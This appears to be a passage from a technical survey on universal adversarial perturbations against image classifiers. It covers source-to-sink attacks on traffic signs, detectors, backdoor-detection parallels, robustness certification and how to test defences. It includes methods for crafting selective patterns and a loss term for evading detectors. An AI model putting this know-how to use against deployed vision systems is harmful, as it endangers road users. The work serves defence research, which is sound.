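| Attack | Source fooling | Spillover | Sink's share, normal → attacked | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average | 75% | 16% | 0.1% → 16% | 60 |
| ImageNet, photocopier to castle, α = 2 | 90% | 9% | 0.1% → 9% | 110 |
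| ImageNet, hypothetical | 75% | 0% | 0.1% → 0.2% | 100,000 |
| Traffic signs, average | 86.7% | 1.2% | 2.3% → 5.5% | 1,250 |
| Traffic signs, "turn right" to "turn left" | 89.0% | 0.2% | 2.3% → 4.6% | 2,200 |

On ImageNet, the monitor depends almost entirely on spillover. It would usually raise an alarm before the attack had affected any source image, since 60 random images have only about a 6% chance of including one from the source class. On traffic signs, less than a tenth of the increase for "turn left" comes from spillover, and the rest comes from misread "turn right" signs. By the time a car had passed 2,200 signs, it would have misread about 45 of them.

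The missing "turn right" predictions are easier to notice than the extra "turn left" ones. Among 900 signs, a classifier would normally output "turn right" about 21 times. During the attack it would do so only two or three times, assuming it didn't start giving that label to other signs. A monitor that raised an alarm at six or fewer "turn right" predictions would meet the same error limits with 900 signs instead of 2,200. But the car would still have misread about 19 signs by then.

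Real traffic is less regular than these calculations assume. A camera films the same sign in many successive frames, so the monitor has to count signs rather than frames. The mix of signs also differs between a motorway and a city centre, and the share of "turn left" could double on some routes without any attack. A 160-fold increase would stand out in most settings, but an album of photographs of one dog would also trigger the 60-image rule. An attacker can also reduce the excess by switching the pattern on only some of the time. When the excess is small, the number of images the monitor needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the excess, so halving it requires about four times as many images.

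### Examining each image

A detector that looks for the pattern itself doesn't have to wait for errors to accumulate. Akhtar and colleagues built one around their perturbation rectifying network, the cleaner described in the previous section. It works in four steps:

1. Pass the image through the rectifier and subtract the result from the original, which leaves whatever the rectifier removed.
2. Convert this difference to greyscale and apply the discrete cosine transform, the same breakdown into waves that JPEG uses.
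3. Take the logarithm of each wave's strength.
4. Give these values to a support vector machine, a simple classifier trained to separate clean images from perturbed ones.

Akhtar and colleagues tested the detector on the same mix of clean and perturbed images as the rectifier. With a budget of 10, it correctly identified 98.5% of images as clean or perturbed for GoogLeNet, 97.8% for CaffeNet and 98.6% for VGG-F. These figures combine both kinds of image, so they don't give separate rates for missed attacks and false alarms. All the perturbations were untargeted and fooled the network on at least 80% of images.

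When Akhtar and colleagues trained the detector on patterns with limited overall length and tested it on patterns with a per-pixel limit, its accuracy fell to 81.3% on GoogLeNet but stayed at about 98% on CaffeNet and VGG-F. They attribute the drop to GoogLeNet's per-pixel patterns being weaker overall, with an average length of about 2,400 compared with 2,850 for the other two networks.

Selectivity alone doesn't hide a perturbation from such a detector, because an image of a stop sign that keeps its label still carries the full pattern. But if the rectifier fails to remove a selective pattern, a risk raised in the previous section, the detector has little to recognise. Since every image carries the same pattern, a detector that misses it on one image is also likely to miss it on many others.

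Selective patterns are more likely to evade detectors that look for a pattern's effect on the classifier. One such detector runs a second, "shadow" classifier, which the developer trains to output the wrong labels that universal patterns cause, even for clean images. The two classifiers disagree on clean images and agree on perturbed ones, so the detector treats close agreement as a sign of attack. When a source-to-sink pattern is added to an image outside the source class, such as a stop sign, the main classifier still labels it correctly. The two classifiers would probably disagree, and the image would look clean. At best, the detector would flag source images, and only if the shadow classifier had learned to give them the sink label.

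Low entropy in a deep layer is another possible warning sign. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports that, in ResNet-50, this entropy was 7.1 for clean images and 5.62 for images with an ordinary targeted pattern. The paper gives no detection rates, and a selective pattern might lower the entropy less.

Reported results for recent detectors are even better on perturbations made for single images. *USAD* (2026) describes statistical tests that compare uncertainty in the model's outputs. On an ImageNet vision transformer, they detected three standard attacks and AutoAttack every time, starting at a budget of 1. An earlier test, SAMMD, detected AutoAttack only 69.1% of the time at that budget. None of these attacks uses a universal pattern, so the results are little guide to how the tests would handle a selective one.

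### A parallel from backdoored models

Research on backdoors is a closer comparison. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model, often by adding mislabelled images to its training data, so that a chosen pattern, called a trigger, produces a chosen label. Many detectors were built on the assumption that a trigger works on images of every class. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, tested triggers that work on images of only one class.

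They began with ordinary poisoning on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, adding a small box to 200 training images from a single class and labelling them as the target. When images carried the box, the trained model assigned 99.6% of those from that class to the target, and 54.6% of those across all classes. As with universal patterns, using training images from only one class did not confine the effect to that class.

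Tang and colleagues confined the trigger's effect to source images by adding "cover" images, which come from other classes and carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Cover images serve the same purpose as the loss for other classes in a source-to-sink attack. When they made up 1% of the training data, the trigger worked on 98.0% of source images and caused errors on only 4.7% of images from other classes.

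Tang and colleagues then ran four existing detectors against both kinds of trigger:

- Neural Cleanse searches, for each label, for the smallest pattern that moves all images to that label. It flags a label whose pattern is unusually small.
- Activation Clustering checks whether the features of the images in a class split into two groups.
- SentiNet cuts out the part of an image that determines its label, pastes it onto other images and counts how many change their label.
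- STRIP blends the image with randomly chosen clean ones. If the prediction barely changes, a trigger is probably overriding everything else.

The next table gives each detector's share of false alarms when it catches 95% of attacks. It includes SCAn, which Tang and colleagues designed.

| Detector | Traffic signs: works on all classes | Traffic signs: one source class | CIFAR-10: works on all classes | CIFAR-10: one source class |
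|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SentiNet | 0.1% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SCAn (checking whole classes) | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

Neural Cleanse was no better than chance on traffic signs, because a detector that raised alarms at random would also need a false-alarm rate of 95% to catch 95% of attacks. STRIP did better on CIFAR-10. That dataset has only ten classes, so the random images STRIP blends in are more likely to come from the source class. When Tang and colleagues let STRIP use only images from the source class, which a real defender wouldn't know, false alarms on traffic signs fell from 75.4% to 54.2%.

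*Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) found a related weakness. Neural Cleanse easily identified the target label when a trigger had a high success rate, but it could not distinguish models with low-success triggers from clean models. Both results suggest that a search for a pattern that changes the predicted class of nearly every image will miss one that changes only a few.

SCAn avoids this assumption. It splits each image's features into a part that identifies the class and a part that describes variation, such as lighting or pose, and assumes the variation follows the same distribution in every class. It tests whether the images assigned to a class fit one group or a mixture of two. A class that contains both real "turn left" signs and misread "turn right" signs should look like a mixture. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) describes a later detector, CCA-UD by Guo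 and colleagues, which groups the training data into clusters and tests how their centres affect classification. According to the survey, CCA-UD also works on source-specific triggers.

The parallel has limits. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, point out that a true trigger should work only on a model that someone has tampered with, whereas a universal perturbation exploits weaknesses already present in a normal model, though they note that many researchers use universal perturbations as triggers. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, the model learned during training to change its prediction when the trigger appeared on source images but not on others. A source-to-sink attacker has to find a pattern that has this effect on a model without that training. The defender also has no poisoned training images to find, and SentiNet has no small region to cut out when a faint pattern covers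 the whole image.

The two-group test could still work here, since it needs only the images the classifier assigns to each class. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn, when checking images one at a time, needs about 50 attack images before it becomes reliable. If the same number sufficed for the "turn right" pattern, the system would have to process about 2,400 signs to collect them, so the test would be about as slow as counting "turn left" predictions. Nobody has shown that misread source images would form a separate group in this setting, and spillover from many classes could make the groups harder to tell apart.

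### Attackers who know the detector

The face-verification survey notes that attackers can bypass many detection schemes. A source-to-sink attacker would do this by adding a third part to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{nt} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{det}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{det}$ is high when the detector rates an image as suspicious, and γ sets the weight given to avoiding detection. The attacker can compute the pattern on their own copy of the system, so failed attempts don't alert anyone.

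In the adaptive test from *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* described earlier, an attacker evaded an entropy check by keeping entropy at the clean level. This targeted pattern succeeded almost as often on the undefended ResNet-50 as one that ignored entropy (76.4%). Raising entropy to 7.43, above the clean level, lowered success to 56.8%. These patterns did not have to spare any class. A selective attacker must already fool the source class while sparing the others, and having to evade an entropy check as well might raise spillover or lower source fooling.

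Tang and colleagues also tried to evade SCAn by adjusting the trigger step by step. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two GPUs, the trigger was as easy to detect as before. But their attacker could not see inside the model and had to poison and retrain it in every round. An attacker with full access to a fixed model can use its gradients and needs no retraining, so SCAn's resistance in this test is weak evidence of how it would perform against an adaptive universal pattern.

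### The cost of false alarms

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 98.5% of perturbed images and wrongly flags 1.5% of clean ones, and one image in 10,000 is perturbed. Among a million images, it would flag about 98 of the 100 perturbed ones and about 15,000 clean ones. Only about one alarm in 150 would be real. A car that rejected every flagged image would ignore about 15 of every 1,000 unperturbed signs.

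False alarms do much less harm if the system rectifies flagged images instead of rejecting them. Akhtar and colleagues found that rectifying clean images sometimes lowered accuracy on them by 1–2%. If the system rectified only the 1.5% of clean images that it wrongly flagged, average accuracy on clean images would fall by about 0.03 percentage points or less. However, rectifying perturbed images helps only if the rectifier can remove the pattern.

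A tampered camera also makes alarms easier to interpret, because every image from an attacked car would carry the pattern, while most cars would have no perturbed images. The system could therefore wait for ten alarms among 100 separate signs before it reacts. If false alarms are independent, a clean car would reach ten about three times in a million. An attacked car would reach ten 99.8% of the time, even if the detector caught only 20% of perturbed images. A weak detector could thus expose a selective attack within 100 signs, far sooner than counting predictions would, but only if it detects the pattern on some images.

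## Can resistance to a source-to-sink perturbation be proved?

Certification replaces attack tests with a proof. For an image x of class y, a robustness certificate establishes that

$$f_y(x+\delta) > f_j(x+\delta) \quad \text{for every class } j \neq y \text{ and every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where f_j is the logit of class j. The attacker's method and aims make no difference. A certificate for a "turn right" sign therefore also covers every universal or source-to-sink pattern within the budget, whatever that pattern does to other signs.

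*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) defines certified robust accuracy as the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a certificate holds at the given budget. No attack within that budget can push accuracy on the test set below this share. If a share V_s of the source-class test images have certificates, then source fooling on that class's test images cannot exceed 1 − V_s, by the single-class bound in the fourth section. Papers usually report the average over all classes, which may not limit source fooling at all.

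### How a verifier finds a proof

Deciding exactly whether a network is robust on an image is NP-hard, so it can be infeasible even for small networks. Most verifiers instead calculate a lower bound on the margin between the correct class and each wrong one. If the bound is positive, the image is safe. If it is negative, the network may be vulnerable, or the bound may be too loose. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, call a negative result caused by a loose bound a false alarm.

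The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and upper bound on the value of each unit in the network. It is fast, but its bounds are loose because it ignores how units change together. Tighter methods bound the margin by a linear function of δ. Branch and bound tightens the result further by splitting the problem at selected ReLU units into two cases, one for negative inputs and one for positive inputs. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it is exactly linear in each case.

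### Certified accuracy at realistic budgets

Universal attacks commonly use budgets of 8 to 15, but much of the research on certificates uses smaller ones. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) compares recent methods at a budget of 2 on CIFAR-10 and at a budget of 1 on Tiny-ImageNet and a downscaled ImageNet. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), a CIFAR-10 network with 54% clean accuracy had certificates for 50% of 200 test images at a budget of 1 and 39.5% at a budget of 2. An attack at a budget of 2 also left 39.5% of the images correctly classified, so a better verifier could not have certified more of them.

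At a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, the best results come from Lipschitz networks, whose design limits how fast the output can change with the input. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists one from 2025, BRONet, that classified 41.2% of clean Tiny-ImageNet images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 29.0% for the smallest of three perturbation sizes and 12.1% for the largest. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), Lipschitz networks are among the leading methods for perturbations measured by overall length. Certificates based on this measure can be weak against a pattern that changes every pixel slightly, because many small changes add up to a large length.

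### Three source images and one pattern

Certifying each image separately can greatly overstate the danger from a shared pattern. Suppose a pattern changes only two pixels, by u and v, with a budget of 8 for each. The table gives the margin of "turn right" over "turn left" on three source images. No other class scores close to these two.

| Source image | Margin | Lowest margin within the budget |
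|---|---|---|
| A | 3 − u | −5 |
| B | 3 − v | −5 |
| C | 3 + u + v | −13 |

The attacker can fool each image separately, so no image has a certificate, and the per-image limit on source fooling is 100%. But the three margins always add up to 9, so they can't all be negative, and one pattern can fool at most two of the three images. Setting u = v = 8 fools two, because it moves A and B to "turn left" but gives C a margin of 19. The true limit is therefore 67%.

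Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, use the same reasoning for real networks. Let a_i·δ + b_i be a linear lower bound on the margin of image i, and choose weights λ_i that are not negative and add up to 1. At least one margin is as large as the weighted average, so no pattern can fool every image in the set if

$$\sum_i \lambda_i b_i - \varepsilon\,\Big\|\sum_i \lambda_i a_i\Big\|_1 > 0$$

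In the example, weights of one third make the coefficients of u and v cancel, and the left side is 3. A per-image certificate puts all the weight on one image, so the coefficients cannot cancel.

### Certificates for a shared perturbation

To find how many images a pattern can fool, a verifier also has to consider patterns that fool only some of them. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, do this in two steps:

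1. For each image and each wrong class, compute a linear lower bound on the margin as a function of the shared δ.
2. Give each image a variable that is 1 if all its bounds are positive and 0 otherwise, and search all allowed patterns for the one that makes the sum of these variables smallest.

The second step is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The number of such variables depends on the number of images and classes but not on the size of the network.

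Later verifiers link the images more closely. RaVeN tracks how the network's internal values for different images relate at every layer, which takes a lot of computation for large sets. Banerjee and Singh's verifier, RACoon, avoids much of this computation by adjusting the linear bounds of several images together. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh's *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* introduces RABBit, which adds branch and bound. When RABBit proves that no pattern makes the network misclassify every image in a subset, it adds the constraint that at least one of those images keeps its correct label.

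The table compares these methods with per-image certificates. The last two columns give the share of images that provably keep their correct labels under the worst pattern. For RABBit, the per-image column uses the best per-image verifier in the comparison.

| Verifier | Dataset and network | Budget | Images per set | Per-image | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | MNIST, four-layer, ordinary training | 8 | 100 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
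| Zeng and colleagues | CIFAR-10, small ResNet, adversarial training | 3 | 100 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| RACoon | CIFAR-10, small, interval-based training | 6 | 10 | 17.0% | 39.0% |
| RACoon | CIFAR-10, small, certified training | 8 | 10 | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| RABBit | CIFAR-10, small, certified training | 5 | 50 | 55.0% | 59.8% |
| RABBit | CIFAR-10, small, certified training | 2 | 50 | 80.0% | 84.0% |

RACoon's large gains partly reflect a weak baseline. On the network in the fifth row, RACoon certified 51.6%, less than the best per-image verifiers, which use branch and bound. RABBit improved on those verifiers by at most 4.8 points on any network. RABBit's percentages also leave out images the network misclassifies. The fifth-row network has a clean accuracy of only 45.9%, so 59.8% of its correctly classified images is about 27% of all images.

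In a smaller test with five images per set, RaVeN certified 66% on an MNIST network, RACoon 63% and RABBit 82%. Neither RACoon nor RABBit scales to ImageNet networks. Verification may be feasible for traffic-sign networks, since Fukuda and colleagues tested a related verifier on GTSRB. However, they certified a different property, a limit on how much the output can differ between any two similar inputs.

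### Training for certificates

Networks that resist every known universal attack may still be almost impossible to certify. Xu and Singh (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8 in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*. They divided the test images into sets of five, calculated the accuracy they could guarantee on each set against the worst single perturbation applied to all five images, and averaged the results.

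| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, shared pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Per-instance adversarial | 87.25% | 0.0% |
| Universal adversarial | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| Class-wise universal | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| SABR (per-image certified training) | 52.38% | 41.57% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |

In the tests by Benz and colleagues, class-wise training kept 94.8% accuracy under attack. Its certified accuracy is 1.51%, but the verifier's bounds may be loose on such networks, so this figure does not mean that a much stronger pattern exists. Neither attacks nor proofs show where the worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures, which are more than 90 points apart.

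CITRUS, the method Xu and Singh propose, trains a network to be easier to certify against shared patterns:

1. For each image in a batch, compute a perturbation that fools the network on that image.
2. Add each perturbation to all the other images in the batch, but not to its own.
3. Use interval bound propagation to bound the worst loss in a small region around each result.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the sum of these losses.

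CITRUS does not train the network to resist a perturbation that fools only one image, because such a perturbation is of little use to a universal attacker. This omission explains most of the gain in clean accuracy. When Xu and Singh also added each perturbation to its own image, clean accuracy fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified accuracy barely changed, at 40.06%. On Tiny-ImageNet with a budget of 1, CITRUS had the best results of the certified methods they compared, with 35.62% clean and 26.27% certified accuracy.

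CITRUS may be less suited to defending against source-to-sink attacks, which need a pattern that works across one class. In a random batch of five CIFAR-10 images, a given image has about a 34% chance of sharing its class with another. With 43 equally common classes of traffic sign, the chance is 9%. The network would therefore rarely train on a perturbation from another image of the same class. Drawing each batch from a single class would fix this.

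### Certifying one source and one sink

A certificate for a mixed set of images describes average performance, so it can look strong even if a perturbation makes the model fail on one class. A developer concerned about one source class should therefore run the verifier on images of that class alone.

If the developer also fixes the sink, only one wrong label matters. Let a_i·δ + b_i now be a lower bound on the margin of the source class over the sink for source image i. An upper limit on the number of source images that can reach the sink together is the solution of

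$$\max_{\delta,\,r}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i\cdot\delta + b_i \le \tau(1-r_i),\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\quad r_i \in \{0,1\}$$

where τ is a large constant. The variable r_i can be 1 only if the pattern might bring the margin of image i down to zero or below. Dividing the maximum by n gives a limit on κ_t for these images. In the three-image example the bounds are exact, so the program gives 2/3.

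The attacker must also keep images from other classes correctly classified, which can lower this limit. For each image k from another class, the verifier computes linear upper bounds c_k·δ + d_k on the margins of its correct class over each wrong one, and requires them all to be at least zero. Lower bounds for source images and upper bounds for other images both favour the attacker, so the search cannot exclude a pattern that works.

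Suppose a stop sign has a margin of 2 − u over "turn left", and a speed-limit sign has a margin of 2 − v. Keeping the stop sign correct requires u < 2, which rules out fooling A. The attacker can still fool B and C with u = −8 and v = 4, so the limit stays at 67%. Keeping the speed-limit sign correct too requires v < 2, which rules out fooling B. The attacker can then fool only C, for example with u = v = −2, and the limit falls to 33%. Requiring more images to stay correct therefore lowers the limit only if it rules out the patterns that fool the most source images.

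Real source-to-sink patterns disturb other classes, so requiring every image from those classes to keep its label would exclude existing attacks. A more realistic program would allow a stated share of those images to change label. The resulting limit would apply only to attacks that stay within that share, whereas the limit computed from source images alone covers every attack within the pixel budget. Neither limit covers the printed patches in the second section, which have no such budget.

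None of the papers discussed here computes either limit. Zeng and colleagues came closest in a backdoor experiment, where they certified each class separately to find an attacker's target label. They adversarially trained ten networks on the suspect data and ran the verifier on 100 random-noise images. The target class stood out with a high certified rate. This identifies a possible sink but does not show how many images of a given source class a pattern could send there.

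A small source class also makes the result less certain for new images. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, accuracy over the whole population under any allowed pattern is at most t below the certified accuracy on n random images, where

$$(1+4t)\ln(1+4t) - 4t = \frac{4}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\xi}$$

At 90% confidence, t is about 3.5 percentage points for 1,000 images but 17 points for 50. The same argument applies to a single source class. If a verifier showed that no single perturbation could send more than 20% of 50 source images to the sink, the limit for new images of that class would be about 37%.

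The computation looks manageable for traffic signs if the developer starts with source classes instead of source-sink pairs. Suresh and colleagues allowed RABBit one minute per image. At that rate, checking 50 images from each of the 43 classes would take about 36 hours, while checking all 1,806 pairs would take about 63 days. If the first check puts a low enough limit on a class's error, the developer can skip the pairwise checks for that class, because the limit covers every sink.

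## Has any defence been tested directly against a selective attack?

No defence appears to have been tested directly against a selective attack. Benz and colleagues introduced the source-to-sink attack, and Zhang and colleagues introduced the class-discriminative attack, but neither group tested a defence against its attack. The main defence experiments used patterns meant to disturb every class. Some experiments in other settings come closer, but each lacks a chosen source class, a requirement to spare other classes, or a defence.

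### Which attacks the defences faced

The table lists the main attack and defence papers. An attack counts as adaptive if the testers optimised it against the defended system. "Overall only" means the results are averages over all classes.

| Work | Attack in the test | Source class chosen? | Accuracy on other classes? | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benz and colleagues, source-to-sink attack | One class to one sink | Yes | Only the share sent to the sink | No defence tested |
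| Zhang and colleagues, class-discriminative attack | Chosen classes to any wrong label | Yes | Yes | No defence tested |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, fine-tuning | All classes, any wrong label | No | Overall only | Yes |
| Akhtar and colleagues, rectifying network | All classes, any wrong label | No | Overall only | No |
| Shafahi and colleagues, universal training | All classes, any wrong label | No | Overall only | Yes |
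| Mummadi and colleagues, shared training | All classes, any wrong label or one fixed scene | No | Overall only | Yes |
| Borkar and colleagues, feature regeneration | All classes, any wrong label | No | Overall only | In some tests |
| Benz and colleagues, class-wise training | All classes, any wrong label | No | By class, under one pattern for all | Apparently |
| Yu and colleagues, norm clipping | Patches for all classes | No | Overall only | Yes |
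| Weng and colleagues, comparison of attacks | All classes, any wrong label | No | Overall only | No |
| Xu and Singh, certified training | Any pattern shared by five random images | No | Overall only | The proof covers every attack |
| *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* | All classes, mostly one chosen label | No | Overall only | In some tests |

Four of these defences are older than the selective attacks, which date from 2019 and 2020. Later researchers could have included the attacks in their tests. Benz and colleagues, three of whom had worked on both selective attacks, describe them in their 2021 paper on class-wise training. But they tested their hardened networks only with a single pattern for all classes, so they didn't measure how well the networks resist an attack on one class.

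In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao cite the source-to-sink attack as an example of a threat to self-driving cars, but in every attack they tested, the attacker wanted all images to receive the target label. Besides their main attack algorithm, they tested four others, including one that confines the perturbation to 2% of the image. Average success ranged from 49.7% to 79.0% before the repair and from 0.9% to 2.9% after it. This is good evidence that the repair works against more than one algorithm, although the perturbations appear to have been made before the repair.

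Zhang and colleagues' algorithm is also stronger than the one used in several early tests. When set to attack all classes, it fooled VGG-19 on 94.2% of images, compared with 77.8% for Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' original algorithm at the same budget. Some defences might therefore do worse against it even when it doesn't have to spare other classes.

A direct test may still exist under another name, because researchers call related attacks "double targeted", "class-discriminative", "class-wise" or "label universal". Weng and colleagues list both selective attacks as "targeted", although the class-discriminative one succeeds with any wrong label.

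### Hiding one class from a camera

Outside image classification, two attacks are designed to leave the rest of the scene unchanged. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) presents a pattern that removes pedestrians from a network's labelling of street scenes and leaves the other labels mostly unchanged. For each training scene, the target was the network's own output, with the pedestrian pixels given the label of the nearest other object. The target therefore specifies both what to hide and what to preserve. There is no single sink class, because a pedestrian may become road in one scene and building in another.

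The attacked network had no defence, and Mummadi and colleagues, including Metzen, did not repeat the attack on their hardened segmentation networks. Doing so would have directly tested a defence against a selective attack. The test would have needed a separate score for pedestrians, because if they cover 1% of the pixels, an attack that hides all of them lowers overall pixel accuracy by at most one percentage point.

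In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2021) attacked object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. They optimised a translucent patch for the camera lens to hide objects of one chosen class while preserving the detection of other classes. The patch hid 42.27% of stop signs, but the detector found only nearly 80% of objects from other classes, so the attack was only partly selective. These detectors had no added defence either.

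The camera stickers of Li and colleagues are a weaker match because their optimisation includes nothing to keep other classes unaffected. The attacked model was again an ordinary classifier.

An attacker can also limit an attack's effect by choosing where to place it. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* describes simulated attacks on three driving systems that combine vision and language models. In one scenario, a patch on a bus shelter is meant to make the car accelerate towards a pedestrian on a crossing. In another, a billboard is meant to make it turn right into a motorway barrier. Patches made for one system kept 73% to 91% of their effect on the others and manipulated 64.7% to 79.4% of the video frames in the critical period.

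These patches need no loss term for other scenes, because a car sees them only at one place on the road. The attack therefore avoids the main difficulty of a source-to-sink attack, whose pattern stays in the image whatever the camera films. The study's high transfer rates suggest that one possible defence, using different systems in different vehicles, would give little protection against roadside patches.

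### A defended classifier attacked one digit at a time

Rando, Traoré and colleagues (2025), in *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences*, trained a classifier on MNIST's handwritten digits with defensive distillation, then attacked it with separate patterns for the digits 1, 4 and 9. The paper is about optimisation without access to gradients, and universal perturbations are one of its test problems.

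The distilled network learns from another network's output probabilities, and both use a "temperature" T, which divides the logits before the network turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Rando and colleagues trained with T = 100 and then reset it to 1. If one digit's logit is 170 higher than another's, the network assigns the first digit about 5.5 times the probability of the second at T = 100, but about 10 to the power of 74 times at T = 1. Nearly all the probability then goes to the network's answer. Small changes to the image barely change these probabilities, which can hinder an attack without removing the underlying weakness.

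For a digit c, the attack looks for the pattern that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\Big(\log f_c(x_i+\delta)-\max_{j\neq c}\log f_j(x_i+\delta),\ -1\Big)+0.5\,\|\delta\|^2$$

where f_j is the probability of digit j, and the sum runs over images of digit c. The attack also clips each perturbed image to the valid pixel range. The first term falls as a wrong digit overtakes the right one, and stops falling once the wrong digit leads by a set amount, as in the clamped losses of the second section. The second term penalises large patterns.

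The attacker can see only the network's outputs, so the algorithm estimates gradients by changing the pattern slightly and measuring the effect on the loss. For each image, a complete estimate takes one evaluation of the unchanged pattern and one for each of the 784 pixels, which comes to 785,000 evaluations for 1,000 images. The limit of 10 million evaluations therefore allows at most 12 complete estimates. Between these, the algorithm uses estimates that need fewer evaluations because they cover fewer images and directions.

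The test is adaptive because Rando and colleagues optimised the patterns on the distilled network. Accuracy on the attacked digit fell for each of the three digits tested. The paper plots this decline without tabulating the final accuracies and includes no undistilled network for comparison, so the experiment doesn't measure how much protection distillation gave. Earlier attacks had already defeated distillation.

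The attack also differs from a selective one because it accepts any wrong digit and its loss has no term to protect the other nine digits. On CIFAR-100, a pattern built in this way damaged the other classes almost as much as the attacked ones. Measuring accuracy on the other digits would have taken little extra work, since the patterns already existed. The attack also has no fixed limit on the size of the change. The search starts by darkening each pixel by 30% to 50% of the full range, or 77 to 128 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, and relies on the penalty to shrink the pattern. Its results are therefore not comparable with those of attacks that limit the change to 10 or 15.

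Gupta and colleagues also worked with both single-class patterns and a hardened network, but did not try the one against the other.

### What a direct test would involve

A direct test could take an existing defence and an existing source-to-sink algorithm and proceed as follows:

1. Fix the defence and the perturbation budget, and measure the defended system's accuracy on each class without an attack.
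2. For each source class, compute the strongest pattern possible without trying to spare other classes.
3. Compute source-to-sink patterns through the whole defended system, including any cleaner, with several sinks, starting points and weights for the other classes.
4. Select the strongest patterns on one set of images and measure them on another.
5. Repeat the procedure on the undefended system.

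Step 3 recomputes the patterns because a pattern built on one network can fail on another, even one with no defence. For example, the aircraft pattern that Zhang and colleagues built on VGG-16 lowered accuracy on aircraft by only 0.7 percentage points on ResNet-152. If ResNet-152 had been the defended system, the defence would have appeared to stop the attack almost completely, even if it had no effect.

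A pattern can also become less selective when it is transferred to another network, without becoming harmless. A pattern built on ResNet-152 lowered that network's accuracy by 78.7 points on aircraft and 16.1 points on the other classes. On VGG-16, the drops were 54.7 and 25.4 points. The gap between the two drops shrank by more than half, so a tester who looked only at the gap could miss that the pattern still made VGG-16 misclassify many aircraft.

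The tester should also give the attacker plenty of training images, because restricting them would make the defence look better than it is. With only 100 images per class, the attack was weaker but still worked. The aircraft pattern for ResNet-50 lowered accuracy by 52.0 points on aircraft and 14.6 on other classes, compared with 65.3 and 16.8 with the full training set.

### Comparing attacks at equal damage

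Source fooling means little without the accompanying damage to other classes. Let $\mathrm{Acc}_{nt}(\delta)$ be the defended system's accuracy on the other classes when their images carry the pattern δ. If the attacker tolerates a loss of at most b percentage points there, the best possible source fooling is

$$\kappa^*(b)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\kappa_t(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Acc}_{nt}(0)-\mathrm{Acc}_{nt}(\delta)\le b$$

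A larger b gives the attacker more patterns to choose from, so κ*(b) cannot fall as b rises. With no limit on b, the attack becomes the unrestricted attack on the same source and sink. The next table gives invented results for an undefended system and three defences.

| System | At most 5 points lost elsewhere | At most 20 points lost elsewhere | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70% | 85% | 98% |
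| Defence A | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| Defence B | 10% | 40% | 95% |
| Defence C | 25% | 60% | 30% |

Defence A protects the source class even when the attacker doesn't care about other classes. Defence B stops the precise attack but not the broad one, so its value depends on whether someone would notice the broad attack in time. The attacks on defence C can't all have reached their best possible results, because the unrestricted attacker could also have used the pattern that reached 60%. The unrestricted search must have failed to find a pattern that good, and the tester should improve the search before drawing conclusions from any of the three figures.

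The tester has to vary α, the weight on the other classes, to trace this curve. In the photocopier-to-castle example from Benz and colleagues, an attack with α = 10 had a source fooling ratio of 0% on an undefended network, while α = 2 gave 90%. A test using only α = 10 would have made even a defence that did nothing look perfect.

The tester should also subtract errors that occur without an attack. If a hardened network already labels 15% of clean cat images as dogs, and a cat-to-dog pattern raises this to 20%, the source fooling ratio is 20%, but the pattern added only 5 percentage points. The tester should report both figures, because the user still faces the full 20%.

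Finally, accuracy on the other classes should include accuracy on the worst affected one. If the "turn right" pattern also made a car misread every stop sign, a good average across the other classes could hide that dangerous failure.

### Choosing the source and sink

Benz and colleagues chose ten random pairs per dataset. A random sample can estimate average vulnerability, but it may miss the most vulnerable pairs. If 1% of pairs are especially vulnerable, ten random pairs have only about a 10% chance of including one. A tester would need 299 pairs for a 95% chance.

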